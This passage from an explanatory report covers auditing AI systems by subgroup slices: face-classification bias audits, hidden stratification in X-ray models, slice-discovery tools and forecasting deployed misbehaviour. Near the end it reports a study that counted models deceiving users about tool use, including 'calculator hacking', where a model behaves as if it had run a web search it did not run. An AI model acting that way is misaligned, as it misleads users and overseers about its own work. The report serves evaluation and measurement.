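| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but 61% to 72% of the errors. Breaking the results down by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's service misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, about half its error rate for darker-skinned women.

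The overall figures in the table are worse than those a buyer would have got from an older test set such as IJB-A, a US government set of face images in which only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If each system's error rate for each group had stayed the same, IJB-A's mix of people would have given an overall error rate of about 2% for Microsoft, 3% for Face++ and 5% for IBM.

Image quality could have produced the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included many people of each skin type. In this subset, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could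 still be as high as about 10%. But it included about 154 darker-skinned women, and the lower end of the confidence interval for their error rate is about 17%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The audit was limited to posed portraits of politicians and to two sex categories, which the researchers assigned from names, titles and appearance. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising who they are, so the audit's results are not error rates for police face searches.

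In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018. All three vendors had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, which narrowed the gap, and overall error had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two vendors that the original audit had left out. Amazon's service had an overall error of 8.7% and misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller company, were 6.6% and 22.5%. A buyer who required only an overall error below 10% would have accepted both. The contrast with the vendors in the original audit suggests that being publicly named pushed those vendors to improve, but there were only two comparison companies, and the original audit had no figures for either.

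### Treated and untreated patients

Buolamwini and Gebru could choose their slices in advance because researchers already suspected that skin type and sex mattered. But medical images differ in many ways that nobody records. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of *hidden stratification*, which is poor performance on a meaningful subgroup that the test labels do not distinguish.

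Their main example was a program that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including collapsed lung. Its developers had used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The researchers measured the program's performance by *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

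The program's overall AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. A radiologist then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The program's alarms were right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without.

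The program had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. This worked well on the test set because 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the program did best on the patients who needed it least. The average score mostly reflected its results on those patients.

The paper also includes slices taken from a list of fracture types rather than from a review of mistakes. A program for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist called subtle. That is about four missed subtle fractures, and the exact interval for the true miss rate is roughly 3% to 25%. The evidence that subtle fractures are a problem is fairly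 good, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

### Choosing the best model on average

A buyer choosing among several AI systems often picks the one with the best average score. This serves every slice well only if the systems rank in much the same order on each. Earlier benchmark studies found that models that were more accurate on data like their training data also tended to be more accurate on data from a new source, such as another hospital, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the order can reverse for large parts of the new data.

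The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several collections of images or online comments, then recorded which examples from a new source each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches these examples for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher accuracy on the original data tend to have lower accuracy. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation between the models' weighted accuracy and their accuracy on the original data as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, and the examples with weights near 1 form the subset.

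The largest subset, as a share of the new data, came from chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections of images, and the new data were 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between performance on the original collections and performance on the fifth was 0.86, so models that did better on the former usually did better on the latter. On a selected subset of 55,000 new images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse.

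Both figures can be true because a large gap between models on a minority of cases can outweigh a small gap on the rest. Suppose model A beats model B on the original data. At the new hospital, three quarters of patients belong to a group for which A is right 84% of the time and B 86%. For the remaining quarter, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. Overall, A is right for 85.5% of patients and B for 79.5%, although B is slightly more accurate for the larger group.

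*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT EECS, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The published negative correlation shows only that better models tended to do worse on the subset, not that the top model came last. The subset's size, 55,000, is not a count of patients whom the better models served worse, because the subset can include images that every model classifies correctly without changing the direction of the correlation.

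An obvious objection to the whole method is that anyone who searches 71,433 images for unfavourable ones will find some. Salaudeen and colleagues answer part of this well. They used one set of models to select the images and another to measure the correlation. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker, when the two sets had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. If the search alone produced the effect, it should also find large reversed subsets in every dataset, but in a collection of sketches the largest clear reversal covered only 250 of 3,929 images.

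But the researchers held back models but not images, so their result doesn't show that next year's patients will include a similar group. To show that, someone would have to describe the subset, find matching patients in fresh data and test again. The subset is hard to describe. The label "Pleural Other", for a condition of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, a difference far too small to define a slice. The collapsed-lung slice also came from looking at mistakes, but another hospital can use its description, "no chest drain", to repeat the test on its own patients.

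The result also applies to models trained for one task. The researchers then tested general vision-language models, which accept pictures and text, without training them further. The correlations on the selected subsets were between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers caution that this does not show that the general models are robust, because both sets of images may have been new to those models, or both may have been familiar.

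### Subjects and skills in language-model benchmarks

Benchmark questions for language models rarely include information about a user, so audits of these models usually break scores down by subject or skill. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. A language model labels each question by subject, by skill and by whether it concerns a particular culture. On validation sets, 87% of the subject labels and 97% of the skill labels were correct.

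The researchers then tested 15 openly available models on 32,954 English questions. Among pairs of models with overall scores within five percentage points of each other, the median overall difference was 1.24 points. The same pairs typically differed by an average of 4.70 points within subject categories and 5.02 within skill categories. In 29.5% of all pairs, one model was better at science and the other at art and sports. Chance probably explains little of the difference by skill, since there are only three skill categories and most should contain thousands of questions. These gaps are much smaller than those in the face-analysis audit. They matter to a buyer choosing between two models with similar overall scores, but they do not show that either model fails.

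Rankings based on votes have a similar weakness. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two language models' replies and choose the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and related topics, and the ranking of the 53 models changed from topic to topic. Over 1,000 prompts were greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of these, although the replies often hardly differed. A housing office would learn little from that ranking about how well the models would serve its own claimants.

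Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number called Harmony to show how well an average represents a model's performance across a benchmark. They first group questions to which the model responds in a similar way, and compute its accuracy in each group. Each group then gets a weight, its share of the questions multiplied by a closeness factor. This factor is 1 if the group's accuracy equals the benchmark average, and it drops quickly towards 0 as the accuracy moves away in either direction. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, they calculate

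H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k,

where p₁ is the weight of group 1 and k is the number of groups. The top line is the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Dividing by ln k, the highest possible entropy for k groups, gives a result between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that every group has equal weight, and a value near 0 means that a single group has almost all of it.

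Researchers calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed very similar questions to make each benchmark more balanced. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony, which may explain some of the contrast, though they also examined how sensitive the results were to the share of questions removed.

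Harmony is a poor acceptance criterion, because it can be low when a model fails on no group and high when it fails on one. If a model is equally accurate on two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a benchmark's questions, Harmony is only 0.47. If a benchmark has twenty groups of equal size, and a model answers 95% of questions correctly in nineteen of them and none in the last, Harmony is 0.98, because the last group's weight falls to practically zero and the other nineteen share the rest equally. Harmony can help a reader notice that an average needs a closer look, but a buyer still needs the score for each group.

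### Comparing languages

The benefits office would particularly like to know how much worse a model is in Somali than in English. Comparing published scores in two languages often doesn't measure such a gap, because the tests contain different material. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the English version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, leans towards humanities and social science, while 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

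As with the office's old and new assistants, a difference in the mix of questions can create an apparent gap or hide a real one. Asking the same questions in each language avoids this. The office could take 300 English enquiries and have people who know both Somali and the benefit rules translate them and check the expected answers. Machine translation would be cheaper, but a mistranslated question would look like a failure of the assistant. The office should also run this test on the exact model it plans to buy, because the BenchHub and Harmony results come from openly available models, and the gap may be larger or smaller in a leading commercial system.

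### Wrong labels and harder cases

A poor score on a slice may reflect mistakes in the labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a program that classifies X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images that showed metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist had rechecked the labels and found that only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were marked abnormal. A program trained on such labels will learn to overlook the disease, and a test that uses them will count some of its correct answers as errors. The true gap could therefore be smaller than the measured one, which experts could check by relabeling the slice.

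Label errors could also affect the OODSelect results. If a label is wrong, a more accurate model is more likely to be marked wrong, so a cluster of wrong labels would produce the reversal that the algorithm selects for. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the images that models misclassified most often, and on those images the correlation was close to zero. This is good evidence that OODSelect does more than collect difficult images, but it does not rule out wrong labels. Having experts review a random sample from each subset would help. Wrong labels are a much less plausible explanation for the face-analysis gap, because the people were public figures whose names and titles were known.

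Some slices also contain harder cases. A collapsed lung without a drain is probably harder for a program to recognise, since a tube in the chest is easy to see. This difficulty doesn't excuse the program's errors, because the patient needs the diagnosis either way, but it does matter when the buyer sets the limit. A program that misses 10% of subtle hip fractures is no worse than radiologists if they also miss 10%, but much worse if they miss 2%. The buyer can't tell which is the case from an audit that reports only the program's error rate.

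### Cause and harm

An audit of this kind can show that a gap exists and estimate its size, but finding the cause takes a different experiment. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) changed the skin tone in face images and checked whether the classification changed too. They concluded that skin type did not drive the gap. After cropping the images to remove hair, they also ruled out hair length. Makeup on the lips and eyes strongly predicted that a classifier would label a face as female.

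Most of these researchers worked at IBM, one of the audited vendors. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) notes that they used an open-source classifier, so their finding may not hold for the commercial services. The finding is compatible with the audit, however. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training images. If they were right, better lighting would do little to improve accuracy for darker-skinned women, but a wider range of training images might help a lot. A buyer can reject a system without knowing which explanation is correct, but the vendor needs to know in order to fix it.

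The size of a gap also doesn't reliably show how much harm it does. In the X-ray audits, the AUC was 0.15 below the overall figure for degenerative joint disease and 0.10 below it for collapsed lungs without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the larger gap was unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding, and they found the smaller gap far more worrying. The harm from the smaller gap still depends on how a hospital uses the program. A missed collapsed lung may not harm the patient if a radiologist reads every image promptly anyway, but if the program decides which images the radiologist reads first, the untreated patient could wait for hours.

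## Experiments in finding failing slices nobody has named

A radiologist found the slice of patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain only by reading through a program's mistakes. Until then, nobody could have written a criterion for them. Reading the mistakes is still the most common way to look for such groups, but it gets harder as the number of mistakes grows. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues use a popular image classifier to pick out cars among 50,000 photographs. They print all 155 of its errors and invite the reader to look for a pattern, which is slow work. In several of these, the classifier had correctly identified a car that somebody had labelled as something else.

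Researchers have therefore written programs that look for the patterns, a task they call *slice discovery*. The programs differ mainly in the information they search.

### Searching combinations of recorded properties

If every test case comes with recorded properties, such as language, topic and length, a program can try the properties in combination. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) introduced SliceLine, which does this exhaustively up to a chosen number of properties. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the steps. The program first forms a slice for each single property and drops any slice with too few cases. It scores the rest with a formula that favours high error rates and large slices, with a setting for how much each counts. Then it combines properties in pairs, then in threes, and updates a list of the worst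 slices after each round. It can skip most combinations because, for example, if there are too few enquiries in Somali, there are also too few in Somali about eviction.

With so many combinations, some will look bad by luck. Twenty yes-or-no properties give 40 slices with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. Even if failures were unrelated to every property, on average about 500 of these 9,920 slices would appear significant at the 5% level. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes an early search program called Slice Finder, warns about such false positives. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) builds hypothesis tests into a search designed for very large datasets.

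This kind of search also cannot find a slice that depends on a property nobody recorded, so it would have missed the patients without a drain.

### Clustering by content and error

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed, needs no recorded properties. It works in three steps.

The first step turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino uses a model such as CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions and can place a phrase in the same space as the images it describes.

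The second step sorts the images into clusters that are alike in content and in the kind of mistake the classifier makes. Domino assumes that each cluster has a typical position in the space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For an image with position z, true label y and prediction ŷ, the fit to cluster j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

P(j) is the cluster's share of all images, and the other terms give the probability of seeing that position, label and prediction in the cluster. The exponent γ sets how much errors affect the grouping. At zero, Domino would group images by content alone, while a high value makes it group images with the same kind of error even if they look less alike. Domino starts from a rough guess, then alternates between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each cluster and updating each cluster's typical position,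 labels and predictions from the images that belong to it. A cluster in which most labels are "car" and most predictions are "not a car" is a candidate slice of missed cars.

The third step finds a description for each cluster. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding for the cluster's most common class, which here is cars. It then compares the remainder with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. For the car classifier, one cluster contained photographs taken from inside a car. Others contained vintage trucks and police vehicles, and one had no visible theme.

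### Describing language-model failures in words

An office with graded replies could cluster its enquiries much as *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clusters benchmark questions. A language model writes a short description of the skill each question requires, and an embedding model turns the descriptions into numbers. The program splits the questions into clusters and keeps splitting them until every branch ends in a single question. A language model then names each branch by summarising the ones below it. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got 75.1% right when counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% when analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

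To list weaknesses, the program moves down the tree and tests whether accuracy at each branch is significantly below a chosen limit. It reports a branch only if every sufficiently large branch directly below it also falls significantly below the limit. Otherwise it looks further down, so it does not report a weakness in abstract algebra as a weakness in algebra generally. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests but suggest choosing a different limit to compensate, which leaves the chance of a false finding unknown.

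A weakness on such a list may come from the grader rather than the model. When Zeng and colleagues applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of the prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

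BehaviorBox, by Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), compares two language models without counting errors. For each word in a large collection of text, it records the context and the probability each model gave to that word. A small neural network then finds recurring features of the text for which one model predicts better, and another language model names them. The features are very specific, such as the "were" in "if you were". Two pairs of models with nearly equal average scores for predicting text differed on more features than any other pairs in the study.

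Tjuatja and Neubig checked some of these features on new text that two models wrote freely. They counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that the features associated with one model or the other. Six of the eight differed significantly in the expected direction. Tjuatja and Neubig call the method a tool for generating hypotheses. A buyer would still have to find out whether any of the differences affects the quality of a reply.

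### Scores on planted slices

Nobody has a full list of failing slices, so researchers can't easily measure how many a discovery method misses. Instead, they plant slices and check whether the method finds them. In one example, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected photographs of celebrities so that people with glasses usually also wore a necktie, then trained a program to detect neckties. The program correctly classified 99.1% of the people without a necktie, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Their discovery method, Domino, received the photographs, labels and predictions, but no information about glasses. The top ten images in one of its clusters all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

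They built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some planted slices were rare in the training data, some involved a misleading association like the one with glasses, and some had unreliable labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

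For misleading associations in photographs, a much simpler method did better. It only sorted cases by true label and prediction, for example putting all the false alarms together. This probably works because such an association produces one dominant kind of mistake. In the necktie example, most of the false alarms would be people with glasses. The collapsed-lung slice also involved a misleading association, so an office should try the simple sort before paying for a more complex method.

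EvalTree also did better than two earlier methods at finding planted weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues chose ten weaknesses for each of two benchmarks and generated simulated results with more failures on the questions that tested them. The scores are useful for ranking methods, but they are weaker evidence of how often a method will succeed on a real product, because researchers could already name and label every planted slice.

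Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried a version of Domino on medical images without planting any failing slices, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. In chest X-rays, the program they tested had accuracy below 60% in some clusters and around 90% in most. Grouping patients by recorded properties such as age and sex did not reveal gaps that large.

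Their most extreme result, from photographs of skin lesions, needs more caution. In one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, the program was right only 5% of the time, compared with 2.3% if it had called every lesion malignant. Because the method groups images partly by prediction, the cluster may be little more than a collection of false alarms. It would become a useful slice if a dermatologist could say what the lesions have in common without knowing the program's predictions.

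### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Somebody has to describe a cluster before an office can write a criterion for it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices from a program that recognises objects in everyday photographs. Domino produced some of the slices, a similar method called PlaneSpot produced others, and the rest were random selections of the program's errors. For each slice, the students described a group of photographs on which they thought the program did badly.

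The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the program's accuracy on the group was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of those checked, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

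Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods preferentially select errors. Suppose a program misses the stop sign in 20 of 400 snowy photographs, which is no worse than its usual rate. If a method puts those 20 in one slice, the user sees only snowy photographs with missed signs and wrongly concludes that snow is the problem.

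The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The study was small, and the students had no special knowledge of the subject. A caseworker might do better with housing enquiries than the students did with photographs, but would still need to check the description on new cases.

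### A search with a built-in check

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a procedure called JANUS for making that check. In the paper's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code from documents full of tables. In half of the questions, one table led directly from a project to its code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the code.

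The model answered 102 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the long lookup chains and 7.5% on the short ones, so the long chains accounted for 52 of the 58 errors. In one case, the model gave the vendor's key as the answer, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

The researchers deliberately made the long chains difficult, so the experiment tests whether JANUS can recover a pattern they expected. JANUS starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, drawn up without looking at the errors it will analyse, rather than inventing slices itself. In this experiment the list had ten properties, including long chains, distracting rows and some combinations. The researchers split the questions at random into a discovery half and a held-out half, with 80 questions in each.

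On the discovery half, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between questions with a property and questions without it. It then makes 200 *decoys*, each by shuffling one property's yes and no labels among the questions while leaving the errors where they are. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original property, but they are assigned at random, so any difference in error rate is due to chance.

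The decoys determine how large a difference must be to count. For any threshold, JANUS estimates the share of false findings as

(L / K) × D / R,

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, D the number of decoys that reach the threshold and R the number of real properties that reach it. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. In the experiment, six of the ten properties showed a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. At that threshold, as many as 12 of the 200 decoys could have passed, since (10 / 200) × 12 / 6 is exactly 10%.

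In the last step, JANUS confirms a property only if the difference in the held-out half has the same direction as in the discovery half and is at least ten points. All six properties passed. Five involved long chains and so reflect one underlying problem. The sixth was surprising because the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the end of their tables. The difference for long chains shrank from 67 points in the discovery half to 48 in the held-out half, so the first figure should not be reported alone.

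The researchers also applied JANUS to questions from two public benchmarks: MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which involves long documents. JANUS confirmed nothing on either benchmark. They then simulated tests of the same size in which one property raised the error rate, to see how often JANUS would confirm it.

| Test | Correct answers | Properties checked | Properties confirmed | Chance of confirming a true 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
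|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 102 of 160 | 10 | 6 | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 84 of 150 | 7 | 0 | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 56 of 115 | 41 | 0 | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

If one group failed 40% of the time and another 55%, JANUS would nearly always have missed the difference. As Repantis and colleagues point out, the two empty results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether moderate gaps exist.

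The researchers also report that the decoys did no better than a standard significance test for each property, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of tests. The standard test selected the same six properties and none on the benchmarks, and it raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the errors in the LongBench v2 data so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one property 8.5% of the time, against 1.4% for the standard test with the same held-out check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to about 4%. An office with a statistician can use the standard test instead of the decoys and keep the held-out half.

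Checking results on a held-out half of the data was useful whichever test was used first. SliceLine found groups of LongBench v2 questions with error rates of 85% to 93%, against 51% overall, which would look alarming in a report. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on texts dense with names in one half of the data, but only 5 points lower in the other half.

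### From a discovered slice to a criterion

Suppose the benefits office searches its 1,000 graded replies and finds that the assistant failed on 9 of 20 enquiries in which the claimant pasted in a landlord's letter. The office can't use those 20 cases to accept or reject the assistant on this slice, because it chose the slice for its high failure rate. It can still apply the criteria it set before the search.

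It should first write a definition that two caseworkers would apply in the same way, then collect new enquiries that meet the definition, without regard to how the assistant answers them. If the true failure rate is near 45%, a small sample is enough to find failures, because the chance that ten new cases would all pass is about 0.3%.

If the assistant instead fails on only one of 20 new cases, the alarming first figure was probably due to chance, but the true failure rate could still be almost 25%. JANUS tests whether a slice is worse than the others, whereas the office needs to know whether the slice meets its limit. Showing that it meets a 5% limit takes at least 59 cases without a failure, as it would for any other slice.

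An office that finds no failing slice should report how large a gap in failure rates its search could have detected. A standard test of a single slice named in advance needs about 170 cases inside the slice and 170 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 55%. A search over many slices needs more cases, and adding cases will not reveal a slice that the search cannot describe.

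## How well representative test sets predict performance in use

Passing 59 or 299 cases in a slice gives the benefits office evidence about next year's performance only if the cases resemble what claimants will ask and the assistant behaves in the test as it will at work. Developers can check both assumptions by forecasting how often a model will misbehave and then measuring how often it does after release. The forecasts published so far have been informative, but some were wrong by a large factor.

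### Building the set

The office first has to define the population it is sampling. Last year's enquiries and last year's claimants are different populations, because one claimant may write thirty times. The office should sample enquiries to estimate how often a reply will be wrong, and claimants to estimate how many people will get a wrong reply. Its records will also miss some future users, such as people who gave up on the telephone queue but would write to an assistant. A pilot in which caseworkers check every reply before it goes out would reach some of them.

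A simple random sample of 1,000 enquiries might contain 60 in Somali and 40 from people facing eviction within a week. The office can draw more of both, provided it records each slice's true share of all enquiries. In this example, urgent enquiries in any language go into the urgent slice, so that no case counts twice.

| Slice | Share of enquiries | Cases tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
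| Urgent evictions | 4% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Other enquiries in Somali | 6% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Everything else | 90% | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The test produced 125 failures in 1,000 cases, but the expected failure rate in use is lower than 12.5% because the test contains a much larger share of difficult cases. Weighting each slice's failure rate by its share of enquiries gives 0.04 × 15% + 0.06 × 20% + 0.90 × 5%, or 6.3%. The extra rare cases slightly widen the margin of error for this overall figure, from 1.5 percentage points either way in a plain random sample to about 1.9, but they narrow the margin for Somali from about 10 points to 4.5.

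If the Somali share later doubles to 12% and "everything else" shrinks by the same amount, the office can put the new shares into the same sum and get 7.2% without new tests. But if the eviction rules change, the old urgent cases will test the assistant on outdated law, so the office will need new ones. It should run the old and new sets once on the same version of the assistant to find out how much of any change in the score comes from the questions.

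The office should keep part of the set hidden from its own developers and from the vendor. It should put all of a claimant's cases in either the hidden part or the visible part, because a developer who has seen one of a person's messages about a landlord has practically seen the others.

### Forecasts from production conversations

The most detailed comparison of forecasts with later use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after the user's message, and had a model that OpenAI had not yet released write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After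 the release, the same grader marked real conversations with the new model.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although the forecasts included a software change they had made after the release. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

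Across all the models, the forecasts differed from the later rates by an average factor of 1.75, and most fell within a factor of two to five. The correlation between forecast and later rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation does not show that the forecasts were accurate, since forecasts three times too high in every category would have had a correlation of 1. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

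Williams and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with two simpler methods. One extrapolated from OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as for the previous model.

| Categories in which the simulation was closer | All | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
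| Against the tests on difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Against assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

The advantage of representative prompts over difficult ones was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). On the accuracy measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They point out that it did better where rates changed, which is when a forecast matters most. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did necessarily makes the no-change assumption look worse. The results suggest that representative prompts predicted rates better than difficult ones did, and that the previous model's rates were about as good a guide when the new model was similar.

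The same grader produced both the forecasts and the later figures, so a fault that it always overlooks would be missing from both. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI predicted the number of replies its grader would flag, which could differ from the number of bad replies. Its sample also left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. If a benefits office left out conversations with attached files, its test set would be missing every conversation in which a claimant attached a letter from a landlord.

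An office that relies on such a forecast should leave a margin for error. Suppose it will tolerate a fault in 1% of replies and the forecast is 0.4%. If the true rate is 1.75 times the forecast, it is 0.7%, which is within the limit, but if it is five times the forecast, it is 2%. Williams and colleagues note that even a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

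### When the test environment differs from the product

OpenAI's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the acceptance limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed on the simulated rate and then exceeded the limit in use.

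The forecasts could have been wrong because users asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the harness differed from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. The prompts now matched, so any remaining error had to come from the harness. The harness caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

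This is a strong reason for an office to test the assistant through the same supplier, with the same settings and connection to the benefit tables that claimants will use. A careful sample of enquiries would not have made OpenAI's forecast accurate.

Copying the environment is much harder for agents, which may edit files and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Testing an agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's programming agent. They then showed a third model, the judge, a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the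 original record, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that a different model would catch.

Teams have begun to test consistency over repeated runs before release, and the environment affects these tests too. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a release plan for a system that answers questions about business data. A failed tool call or wrong answer blocks release. If repeated runs of the same question differ, the team reviews them and may train the system further. The plan treats consistency separately because a tool call can run without an error and still use the wrong definition of a figure or ignore a condition the user set three messages earlier.

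CRAFT had not yet launched, so there were no results from use to compare with its consistency in testing. The test probably overstates an agent's consistency. If every run starts from the same clean state and every tool works, the runs will agree more than they would on a day when the benefits database is down. Williams and colleagues deliberately kept unexpected tool failures in their simulations because they often lead agents to misbehave.

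### Before there is any traffic

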